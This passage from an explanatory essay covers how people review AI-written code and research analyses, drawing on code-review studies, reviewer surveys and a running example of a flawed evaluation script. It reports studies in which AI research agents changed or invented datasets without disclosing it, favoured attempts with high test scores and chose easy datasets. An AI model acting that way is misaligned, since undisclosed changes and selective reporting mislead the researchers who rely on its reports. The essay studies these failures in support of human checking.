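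These figures probably overstate what one reading of the code can find. Both combine a design inspection with a code inspection, and both exclude errors that nobody found. Fagan was also promoting the method, although he warned that his results would not represent every situation.

### Review by pull request

According to *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014), few companies adopted formal inspection, because developers and their employers objected to the time and cost. Most programmers now use a lighter kind of review built around pull requests. Reviewers read the change on a website when it suits them and comment on particular lines. The author replies or uploads corrected versions until the reviewers accept the change.

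Reviewers don't have to hold a meeting, use a checklist or spend a minimum amount of time, so how thorough a review is depends largely on the reviewer. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Only 12% of the pull requests had a review comment from a person. The other 88% did not necessarily go unread, since some reviewers presumably read the code carefully and had nothing to say.

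### How speed and size affect the result

Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool Cisco used, studied this lighter kind of review at Cisco and summarized the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. They reported far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. Smart Bear recommended reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, no faster than about 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It thought anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour was probably not looking at the code at all. The average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, though a few enormous changes could account for that.

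This study is limited because nobody knew how many defects each change contained. If long changes include a lot of routine code, they may have fewer defects per line, which would make careful reviewers look careless. Smart Bear had a similar problem interpreting the 15% of reviews in which the author had added notes to guide reviewers. Reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. Authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and favored the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and considered other parts of the code.

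A better test needs an estimate of how many defects there were to find. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used two datasets, covering 371 and 246 programs, from a course in which programmers recorded the defects they found at each stage. After adjusting for programmers' ability, they concluded that review speed affected how many defects people found. Programmers who read at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs.

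Reading slowly helped only modestly, however. Paulk's dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), compared slow and fast code reviews from the same course. Programmers found 52% to 55% of the defects at up to 200 lines an hour and 42% to 44% at higher speeds. Whether they kept to the limit explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between reviews, and performance did not drop suddenly at any particular speed. Most of the programmers read faster than the course recommended.

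Paulk also analysed 162 formal inspections by an experienced organization that maintained a highly reliable system, and found no detectable effect of speed. He suggested that the organization had so many checks that a weakness in one made little difference.

The programmers in the course were also reviewing their own code, so the results are an imperfect guide to reviewing somebody else's. They already knew what the code was meant to do, but they may have overlooked their own misunderstandings. They reviewed the programs before compiling them (translating them into a form the computer can run), so some of the defects were presumably typing mistakes that the compiler would have caught.

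Still, 200 lines an hour is a reasonable speed to plan with. At that speed, **the researcher would need three hours to read the 600-line evaluation script**, preferably with a break. They would still have to examine the results, the logs of 40 training runs, and `load_questions`, which is in a different file.

Reading at 400 lines an hour would save 90 minutes. If the script had ten defects and the results from the course carried over, the slow reader would find about five and the fast reader about four. The extra 90 minutes would be well spent if the additional defect were the reason the script printed 74.0%, but not if it were a badly worded error message.

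### Why reviewers miss things later in a review

People do not read every part of a change equally well, and an average speed does not show this. Fregnan and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 106 people, most of them software developers. Each participant reviewed a change to five Java files, none longer than 63 lines. The researchers put one bug in the first file and another in the last, and they swapped the two files for about half of the participants. They asked participants to review as they normally would and did not mention the bugs.

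One bug was in a function that calculated discounts. According to a comment just above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels 3 and 4. The other bug was a missing `break` statement, which made the program add an extra charge when calculating the cost of shipping to the UK.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
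|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 people (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 people (52%) | 24 of 56 people (43%) |

The difference for the discount bug is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller difference for the missing `break` could be. On average, participants had the first file on the screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet almost three-quarters of them thought the position of the discount bug had not affected whether they found it.

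Even though these files were short, about half of the participants missed each bug, and 30 of the 106 found neither. Everything they needed to recognize the discount bug was within a few lines of it. The clues to the wrong file in `evaluate` are much farther apart, so reviewers would probably miss that mistake more often.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest two reasons why later files get a worse review: reviewers' attention may fade, or the earlier files may use up their working memory. They also describe an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which people with a larger working memory tended to be better at finding *delocalized defects*. These defects are spread over distant parts of the code, like Letovsky and Soloway's delocalized plans. Working memory was only weakly related to finding other kinds of defect.

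This is a good reason not to read the evaluation script from top to bottom. The researcher could start, while still fresh, with the table of file names, the code that chooses the best variant and the function `evaluate`, and read them side by side. Gonçalves and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers of pull requests see related changes together, according to *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026). Most review websites list files alphabetically instead. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by the same team, only 10% thought alphabetical order was best, and 64% worried that it might make them miss bugs.

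The effect of file order looks much smaller in real projects. Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that 56.7% of the files listed first were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. With rates this high, many of the bugs may have been unrelated to the change under review, which would make any effect of the review harder to see.

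Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so going from two files to ten roughly halves the odds. But files in pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to need a later bug fix, and those in very small or very large pull requests were more likely to need one. The researchers suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context to judge it.

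### Whether a checklist helps

Fagan believed that people have to be taught or prompted to find errors. His code checklists included questions such as whether a test used the correct variable and whether the program passed all the required values to another module. He recommended basing the checklists on errors found in earlier inspections and updating them with experience. His results do not show how much the checklists contributed, because the teams also had preparation time, a moderator and a meeting.

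Some indirect evidence suggests that prompting reviewers works. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which some reviewers saw a comment that pointed out a bug. The comment reminded these reviewers to look for a kind of bug that developers do not usually check for. It did not distract them from other kinds, although the researchers had expected them to focus on that kind and overlook others.

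A checklist could help the researcher in the same way. If it includes "What is in each file that the script opens, and what else did the agent use it for?", the researcher doesn't have to think of the question while reading. But someone must have thought of it beforehand, so a checklist is more useful for familiar kinds of mistake than for new ones.

### What reviewers find instead of bugs

Code reviewers mostly find problems that make code harder to change, such as confusing names and duplicated code, rather than bugs that stop it from working. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Siy and Votta in which such problems made up 75% of the defects found. Reviewing also taught developers at Microsoft and Google about each other's code and made them feel more jointly responsible for it, according to research cited by Fregnan and colleagues.

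These benefits matter less to a researcher who works alone and will use the script once. But a comment about readability can sometimes expose a bug. If a reviewer complained that `questions_b.jsonl` was an unhelpful name, the researcher might rename it something like `questions_for_choosing_variants.jsonl`, and most readers would then see that the final accuracy shouldn't be measured on that file.

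Comments have many purposes, so counting them is a poor way to judge a review. Rahman and colleagues found that files with more comments were no less likely to be part of a later bug fix. Complicated files probably have more bugs and get more comments, so this doesn't mean the comments were useless.

Other evidence suggests that code review does go with better software. According to Rahman and colleagues, McIntosh and colleagues found that software quality was related to review coverage, the share of the code that somebody had reviewed. This is also only a correlation, and teams that review more of their code may also test it better. The experiment with the two planted bugs is more direct evidence that reading catches errors. Of its 106 participants, 76 found at least one bug, but 80 missed at least one.

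## What changes when the code was written by an agent

The participants who looked for a missing `break` or a wrong discount were reading ordinary code with ordinary mistakes. Reviewers of agent-written code have the same memory and attention, but the mistakes may be of a different kind, and nobody may be able to explain the choices behind the code.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how reviewers experience this. It draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had unusually heavy review loads. It also draws on 2,590 responses to a later survey, sent to a random sample of employees who had recently commented on code. Some questions were about how reviewing had changed since colleagues began to write code with AI, which includes both code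 a person wrote with AI suggestions and code an agent wrote alone.

| What reviewers came across | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| A change that was too large | 60% | 13% |
| An author who could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| A review of their own that was less thorough than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| A poorly explained change that took extra time to understand | 42% | 25% |
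| Code that was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Problems the author should have caught | 35% | 28% |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| Code that broke the project's conventions | 33% | 34% |
| The same kinds of mistakes in several pull requests | 24% | 32% |
| Revisions that did not address the reviewer's comments | 24% | 31% |
| A description that left out needed context | 20% | 47% |

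The first five problems became more common and the last three less common. The other three showed no clear change.

These results are based on people's memories of how things used to be, not on counts of errors. Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable responses, and between 242 and 317 people answered each question in the table. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. But the respondents didn't say that everything had got worse, as people who only wanted to complain presumably would have.

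### Code that looks right

A programmer who is confused about a problem often leaves signs of it in the code, such as vague names or a comment that contradicts the next line. Reviewers can use these signs to decide where to look more closely. An agent, however, can produce clear names and tidy functions whether or not it has understood the request.

This idea is part of a theory that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They used a language model to label the arguments in a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, then worked out by hand what the writers believed about cause and effect. According to the theory, reviewers read code less closely when it looks plausible on the surface, so they find fewer errors. They also approve the code sooner, but only because they have examined it less.

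Agarwal and colleagues offer this theory for others to test. Their sources include many early adopters with strong opinions and some companies with products to sell, and AI may have written some of the posts. But the theory fits the survey answers about subtly incorrect code and a story from one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees. An AI-written fix solved the reported problem but broke something in the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, and the team noticed only after accepting the change.

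Reviewers who expect this could compensate by being more suspicious, and many say they are. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI's code less. If they ran out of time to resolve a doubt, 44% would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19% for a person's. For AI code, more of them said that working through the critical cases themselves was what convinced them to approve a change (55%, against 29% for a person's code), and fewer relied on test coverage.

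People may not apply the standards they say they hold. Rahman, Alam and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the revision as human or AI work had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues with 28 participants, those who knew that a language model had written the code did more of some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects.

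So suspicion probably helps some reviewers, but how much is unclear. None of these experiments tested the effect of tidiness. To do that, researchers would need to plant the same bug in neat and untidy versions of a program and compare how many reviewers found it in each.

### Nobody to explain the choices

In the invented script, `load_questions` leaves out long questions. If a colleague had written it, the researcher could ask why. An agent will also answer, but it may give a reason that fits the code rather than the reason for the original choice, especially if it no longer has the records of the session where it wrote the line.

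At a company, a person usually submits the agent's pull request but may not have read it. One reviewer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed said that when asked about a choice, authors would say the AI had made it and they had left it like that. Another kept finding code for situations that might never arise, and when asked, authors often said they hadn't meant to include it. In the survey, 56% agreed that they now spent more effort verifying that a change addressed the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

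Agarwal and colleagues suggest that missing intent harms review in three ways. Reviewers work more slowly because they have to reconstruct the code's purpose, they find the work draining, and they miss errors even when they try hard, because they have nothing to compare the code with. The missed errors are probably the most serious problem for a checker. For example, a checker can't tell whether skipping long questions was a mistake just by reading the code more carefully.

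Not all of the survey answers support this. About as many reviewers said they lacked the author's reasoning more often than before (31%) as said they lacked it less often (33%). Far more thought descriptions had improved than thought they had got worse. One possible explanation from the interviews is that AI now writes descriptions for changes that might once have had none, but often omits the reason for the change. A reviewer can therefore have a good description of what changed but nobody who can defend the change.

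Some of the extra work may show up as longer discussions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Unexplained choices in the code could cause the extra rounds, but reviewers may also ask for changes that they wouldn't have bothered a colleague about, because an agent can produce a new version within minutes.

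A researcher who gives an agent a task is better placed than these reviewers, because they know what they wanted and why, and lack only the reasons for the agent's choices. They could ask the agent to list, as it works, every choice it makes that the request did not settle, including which questions it leaves out. Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey favored similar remedies. Asked to pick the two most helpful practices they had seen, 27% chose having authors review their own change before submitting it, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on the author's intent.

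### Asking an AI to explain the code

When nobody can explain a change, reviewers often ask an AI to explain it. Of the developers who told Newman and colleagues how they used AI in reviews, 79% used it to understand the change or guide their reading.

White and colleagues tested this kind of help in the experiment where students reacted 11.2% more slowly with a chatbot available. The programs were about 30, 45 or 70 lines long. After reading each one, the students answered four multiple-choice questions without the chatbot. The code was still on the screen, but they had little time to reread it.

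Students got an average of 3.22 questions right after using the chatbot and 3.23 without it, so it made no visible difference to their understanding. But they got every question right on about half of the programs, which left little room for improvement. The chatbot might be more useful on harder code.

The students' reactions were still 6.9% slower during the questions, when the chatbot was no longer available. White and colleagues think the chatbot had done some of the work of understanding the program, so the students had to do more of it later. About a quarter described reading the explanation instead of the code, and one thought this had made them miss vital information. But slower reactions could also mean the students were more engaged.

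This experiment can't show whether an agent's code is harder to read, because the researchers wrote all the programs themselves. The participants were also students, and they had to switch between two screens. The result is most useful as a warning that reviewers who rely on an AI's explanations may be working harder than they realize, so waiting until they feel tired could be a poor way to decide when to stop.

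### Longer changes

Oversized changes had the widest gap between "more often" and "less often" answers of any problem in the table. Almost half the reviewers (47%) said they came across one at least half the time. At 200 lines an hour, every extra 100 lines takes another half hour to read carefully.

Many reviewers apparently do not spend that half hour, since they also reported less thorough reviews. Pressure to review faster may be a reason as well as length, because 42% said they felt it more often and 13% less often. Some interviewees blamed managers who expected AI to speed everything up.

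Some of the extra length comes from code that nobody requested, such as the optional settings and helper functions in Gəruslu's field study. Suppose 150 of the evaluation script's 600 lines let it resume after an interruption. The researcher might never use this feature, but would have to read enough of it to check that a resumed run does not count some questions twice.

It is less certain that agents' changes are longer in general. Agarwal and colleagues found conflicting results across studies of public projects. In some, agents' pull requests were larger than people's, and in others they were smaller and more focused. Reviewers at one company could still be right about their own experience, especially if their colleagues use AI to attempt bigger changes than they would have written by hand.

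Length is also easier to control than the other problems. A person can ask for a short script, or divide a task into parts and check each one before requesting the next. About 18% of Newman and colleagues' respondents had seen teams block pull requests that were too large or complex.

### An author's record stops helping

Reviewers read some people's code more carefully than others'. They learn that one colleague tests thoroughly and another forgets to handle empty files, and they check newcomers' work more closely. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it works only if the author's name indicates how the code was produced.

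When developers use AI, the same name can appear on code they tested line by line and on code they barely looked at. One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needed the scrutiny an intern's code would get. The practitioners who answered Rahman, Alam and colleagues put less weight on an author's record when AI had written the code, and more on the size of the change and the expertise of the person who instructed the AI. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29% of them when AI had written the code, and for 15% when a person had.

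A label showing how much AI contributed might restore some of this information. One interviewee said that knowing AI had done the whole job made reviewers ask whether it was the right change at all. Others found such labels unhelpful, or thought it too difficult to say how much of a change was AI's work.

The agent's track record could be a partial substitute. A researcher who has checked fifty of its scripts will have some idea of how often it opens the wrong file. But agents can give different answers to the same request, and a company may replace the underlying model within months. A good record on evaluation scripts may also be a poor guide to how well the agent does statistical analysis.

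*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests from agents with 5,574 from people in the same GitHub projects. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those from people. If reviewers had responded by examining all AI-written code as they would an intern's, one might expect the agents' share to be higher.

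The kind of review differed much more. Among reviewed pull requests, 25% of those from people had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of those from agents. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests told an AI tool to do something, such as fix an error, compared with 1.6% of human comments on people's pull requests. People can write such instructions after reading the code carefully, but they can also pass on an error message without doing so.

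These cases look the same in project records, which also don't show *silent approval*, in which a reviewer accepts a change without leaving a written comment. Duma and colleagues had to treat pull requests without comments as unreviewed, and they did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of GitHub, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine the code in 40.1% of agents' pull requests. Independent review was more common for agents' code than for people's if they counted that developer as an independent reviewer, but less common if they counted the developer as the author.

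### Fewer small slips

AI can also make checking easier. Newman and colleagues found that 71% of reviewers had shifted their attention toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was partly because AI tools now remove many low-level problems before a person sees the code. Reviewers also saw repeated mistakes less often than before. Most of the defects reviewers traditionally found were things like confusing names and duplicated code, so seeing fewer of them could save reviewers a lot of attention.

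The survey doesn't show directly that agents make fewer slips, because nobody counted the errors. Some reviewers had also moved to higher-level concerns because there was too much code and they no longer had time to read every line, so they could have missed slips.

The checking left to people may also be harder. Pennington's programmers made more mistakes about the purpose of code than about single operations, so if AI handles the small slips, people spend more of their time on the questions they more often get wrong. This might help explain why 56% of reviewers told Newman and colleagues that code review drained them more than before, while 24% disagreed, and why 53% had less patience and focus for it. The number of pull requests is another likely cause, since 56% found it harder to keep up with them than before.

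Most respondents thought using AI in their reviews had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their work. Yet those who used AI found it no easier to keep up, and were slightly more likely to be struggling. The tools may not have caused this, since people with too much to review have the most reason to try them.

### Why rare errors may be harder to catch

Suppose a researcher spends three hours reading each of 100 scripts, 20 of which contain a serious error, and catches half of the errors. That takes 300 hours, or 30 hours for each of the 10 errors found. If a better agent makes a serious error in only four of 100 scripts, a researcher who reads just as carefully will find two, and each will take 150 hours to find.

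After reading twenty sound scripts in a row, most people would expect the next one to be sound too, and would read it faster and less carefully. Psychologists have studied this in other tasks. In experiments on *low-prevalence search*, people look through many pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. They tend to miss a larger share of the targets when few of the pictures contain one, partly because they give up sooner on each picture. Research on *automation complacency* has found that people who supervise a machine monitor it less closely when it has been reliable, and are more likely to miss a failure.

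This evidence may not fully apply to code. Someone searching a picture for a weapon knows roughly what weapons look like, while an error in a script can take almost any form. A code reviewer can also run a test instead of looking harder. But code reviewers have the same reason as people searching pictures to speed up when they rarely find anything.

Rarer errors are still an improvement. Even if the researcher became so careless that they caught only one of the four errors, three would remain, compared with ten before. The total would exceed ten only if they also accepted several times as many scripts. The danger is greater for a single important result, because the researcher will be least prepared to find an error in it.

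Evidence from code review is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' code over time and commented on it less. Complacency could explain this, but so could better code. In Agarwal and colleagues' own data, the share of agents' accepted pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for people's code. Both trends could be real if people now look at more of the agents' changes but examine each one less closely.

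## Checking an experimental analysis

Suppose the evaluation script prints 74.0%, and the researcher reads all 600 lines of it and finds no bugs. The new training method could still be no better than the old one, because the conclusion also depends on which data the agent used, what it compared the result with and how many variants it tried.

### Where an analysis can go wrong

The table divides the analysis into seven parts. For each part, it gives a possible mistake and where the researcher could find it.

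| Part of the analysis | Possible mistake | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Some questions have the wrong answer in the key | The question file |
| Split between training and test questions | The model trained on some of the test questions | The training file, compared with the test file |
| Metric (the number that measures success) | Accuracy rises on easy questions but falls on the hard ones that matter | The model's answers to individual questions |
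| Baseline (the result to beat) | The 71.2% comes from a different set of questions | The script or log that produced the 71.2% |
| Exclusions | The script leaves out long questions | The file that defines `load_questions` |
| Statistics | The best of many noisy scores looks like an improvement | The scores of all 40 runs |
| Interpretation | The summary claims that the model "reasons better", but the agent measured only multiple-choice accuracy | The summary, compared with the original request |

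Most of these mistakes would not show in the summary, and several would leave no trace in the evaluation script either.

When an experiment compares two training methods, a mistake that affects only one of them is more dangerous than one that affects both, because it can produce an apparent gain where there is none. Wrong answers in the answer key, for example, would probably lower both methods' scores by a similar amount, so the comparison might still be fair.

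Suppose the 71.2% comes from an older script that tested the existing method on all 1,000 questions, while the agent's script leaves out the 100 long ones. The existing method got 712 questions right, including 50 of the long ones, so it got 662 of the other 900 right, or 73.6%. On those 900 questions, the best variant's gain is 0.4 percentage points, not 2.8. Both scripts work, and both percentages are correct for the questions they cover.

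A wrong metric can be just as hard to notice. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical analyst who asks an AI assistant how many items bought in November were returned. He wants the number of distinct products, which is two, but the assistant counts every unit and answers five. The analyst reads its explanation, skims the code and accepts the number. He discovers the mistake only when he compares his answer with those of two colleagues who did the analysis themselves.

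### A leak that the summary would not reveal

Researchers test a model on questions it did not see in training, because a model can memorize answers. If test questions get into the training data, which is called a *leak*, the score measures memory as well as skill.

Suppose the winning variant trains on 5,000 extra practice questions, which the agent collected from the web and saved as `extra_practice.jsonl`. The summary attributes the gain to the extra practice. But 88 of those questions are also among the script's 900 test questions.

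The existing method gets 641 of the 900 right, which is 71.2%. At that rate, it gets about 63 of the 88 copied questions right. If the new model memorizes the answers to all 88, it gains another 25. Its total is then 666, or 74.0%, even if the extra practice did not help it with new questions.

The evaluation script is correct in this case, and the logs show an ordinary training run. The researcher can find the leak only by comparing `extra_practice.jsonl` with `questions_b.jsonl`. A few lines of code would find exact copies, but reworded questions are harder to catch.

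Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether AI systems look at test data when they shouldn't. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can carry out a research project from idea to finished paper. The task was a new puzzle, so that no model could have encountered it before. Each system had to develop a method for predicting whether a hidden rule would accept or reject a sequence of colored shapes.

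The researchers then reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, because it would disagree with the reversed labels. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

Neither system did so, but both sometimes changed the dataset without disclosing it in the paper. In one run, Agent Laboratory reported 71.0%, above the 70% ceiling, and its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run it invented its own dataset, and faster training was listed in its logs as a reason. Neither choice appeared in the finished papers. The AI Scientist v2 used smaller or invented datasets in five runs and did not always disclose this in its papers.

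These systems used models that are now at least a year old, so newer agents may do this less often. The omission is still a useful example, because a reader of those papers would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Twenty chances to succeed by luck

The agent in the invented example tried 20 variants of the training method. Suppose none of them has any effect, and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, accepting a variant as an improvement only if luck alone would produce a result at least that good no more than 5% of the time.

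Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false success is therefore:

**1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64%**

A common remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each variant would have to pass at the 0.25% level, which brings the chance of any false success back to about 5%. To use it, the researcher has to know how many variants the agent tried, including any it dropped before making the table.

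The 64% is only a rough estimate, because the 20 tests are not fully independent. Each compares a variant with the same 71.2% from the existing method. If that result came from an unlucky run, many variants would look better at once.

Luck could also explain the size of the gain. Suppose that 74.0% is the highest score from the 40 runs, and that scores from repeated runs of one method are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The highest of 40 such scores is, on average, about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. That is 2.8 points, equal to the entire reported gain.

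The researcher could test the winning variant and the existing method on `questions_c`, the file the agent never used. If the variant won by luck, its advantage would probably disappear. But if the agent then tries another 20 variants and picks the one that does best on `questions_c`, the researcher will need another new file.

Small experiments can also miss real improvements. Suppose one variant truly raises accuracy by 1 point, and the researcher compares the average of its two runs with the average of two runs of the existing method. With the same standard deviation of 1.3 points, a test at the 5% level would detect the improvement only about one time in five, and even less often with the Bonferroni correction. A table that shows no clear gain for 19 variants is therefore weak evidence that they don't work.

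Some research systems choose what to report in a way that makes false successes more likely. Luo and colleagues ranked five attempts at a project from best to worst, then reversed the test scores so that the attempt with the best results in training and validation (the stage for choosing between methods) had the worst test score. This change should not have affected which attempt a system chose, but both systems they tested tended to favor attempts with high test scores, even when the other results were weak. A reader of the final paper would see only the chosen attempt and its good test score.

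### What the logs and code add

An agent's choice of test can mislead in a similar way. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory 20 datasets with meaningless names and asked each system to pick four. When The AI Scientist v2 had no other information, 18% of its choices came from the easiest group, close to the 20% expected from an even spread. When it also saw the best existing score on each dataset, the share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered.

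A paper that reports results on four datasets gives little sign of either habit. To test how much a checker could learn from the paper alone, the researchers asked a language model to judge whether each project had such a fault. The model was right 51% of the time with only the paper, about the same as a coin toss, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

The logs helped reveal poorly chosen datasets, arbitrary metrics and selective reporting. The code was more useful for finding evaluations that did not match their descriptions. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for AI-generated research.

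Because the checker was a language model, this experiment is better evidence about where the information is than about how well people would use it. A person might understand the science better but give up before the end of the logs. Even with all the files, the model was wrong about a quarter of the time, so access to them does not make checking easy.

The researcher with the 600-line script should therefore ask for more than the script and the table. The training files, the scores of every run and a record of the attempts the agent abandoned would be the most useful.

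### Which checks people use

In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, 22 professional analysts checked analyses that an AI had prepared. They could read the code and a plain-language explanation, and sort and search the data at each step, but they could not ask the AI further questions.

The analysts usually began by working out what the AI had done, and checked whether the resulting data made sense once they had noticed something wrong. This order saves effort, but it could be a poor way to catch a leak. The steps in the invented example all sound reasonable, so an analyst might never compare the training questions with the test questions.

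Researchers who use AI in their own work often rely on simpler checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts from a mid-2025 survey. Each respondent described one recent programming task and how they had decided whether the AI's work was acceptable.

| Check | Share of accounts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
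| Looked at the output, other than plots | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

The most common check, running the code, reveals the least about whether a conclusion is true. Of the 55 people who described a statistical analysis, 24 ran the code and 18 looked at the output. Seven mentioned only running the code. A few were much more careful. One tried the code on a small dataset with a known answer, and another refitted one of the models without the AI's function to see whether the results matched.

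These figures probably understate how much checking people did, since respondents may not have mentioned steps that seemed obvious. Most respondents used a chatbot such as ChatGPT rather than an agent, so they would have seen the code in small pieces and had a better chance of following it than someone who receives 600 lines at once.

People who reported more checks were not noticeably more confident in their judgment of the output. Their confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task. A researcher's confidence is therefore a poor sign of how thoroughly they have checked.

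Few people asked a colleague, and working with AI may make this harder. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes research teams whose members worked in private AI sessions and struggled to keep a shared understanding of the project.

Biologists who study tissue can check an analysis more directly, by looking at the cells. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten of these biologists using Claude Science, Anthropic's research agent, on their own data. An early step in these analyses is to draw a boundary around each cell in an image. Wrong boundaries make the later measurements wrong, but a biologist can lay the boundaries over the original image and see whether they fit.

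All ten participants inspected images. This was often awkward because biologists need to zoom in and switch between markers, and none of the agent's 75 visualizations was interactive. Four participants opened their data in napari, a separate image viewer. One got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

Eight people had trouble following what the agent was doing. One of them saw that it was still working after it had returned a processed image, and decided to stop it because it was unclear why it was continuing. This person then looked through the files and logs, opened the image in napari and concluded that the agent had done the step correctly.

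The biologists knew their tissue well enough to recognize many mistakes by eye. But they often lack an independent answer to compare with, because experts need time to label cells by hand and may not have done so when an analysis begins. Images also don't show how many versions of an analysis the agent tried before returning one.

### How many errors teams found

These studies describe what people do, but not how many errors they catch. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a randomized trial during 2024. The organizers divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its data and code. Every study contained coding errors that the organizers already knew about.

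Teams had seven hours to reproduce some of the study's numbers, look for errors and suggest further tests of the conclusions. Some teams could not use AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of the AI-led teams could not read the article or the code themselves and had to work through ChatGPT.

| | People only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
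| Major errors found per team | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

Major errors could, in theory, affect the study's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. Minor errors included missing software packages.

Almost all the teams without AI reproduced the published numbers, even though every study had errors in its code. Among the teams without AI that found a major error, finding the first one took about two and a half hours on average, compared with 79 minutes to reproduce the numbers.

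Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in minor errors could be. Teams with ChatGPT may have found fewer major errors because they followed its suggestions instead of looking further. Among these teams, those that used ChatGPT less found more errors, but they chose how much to use it, so other differences between the teams could explain this. The gap in major errors appeared only among teams that used the statistics program Stata, not among those that used R.

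The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its results for AI-led teams are now mostly of historical interest. The later version of the study, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), describes the 37% as probably a lower bound on what AI can do. Agents' near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench suggest that they have since become much better at reproducing results. The trial can't show whether a better assistant would help people find more errors or make them even less likely to look.

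Its error counts also don't measure what share of the errors each team caught, because a study may contain errors that nobody has found. The counts are more useful for comparing the three kinds of team than for estimating how many errors remain.

### When the graders know the question

The social scientists had a published article to compare with the code, but checking is harder when an agent has to choose its own approach to an open question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The graders had worked on the same questions for months, so they were probably better prepared than almost any other reviewer.

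One question was about personas (the characters a language model can take on) and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differs from the data a model is used to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments.

| | Personas | Changes in data |
|---|---|---|
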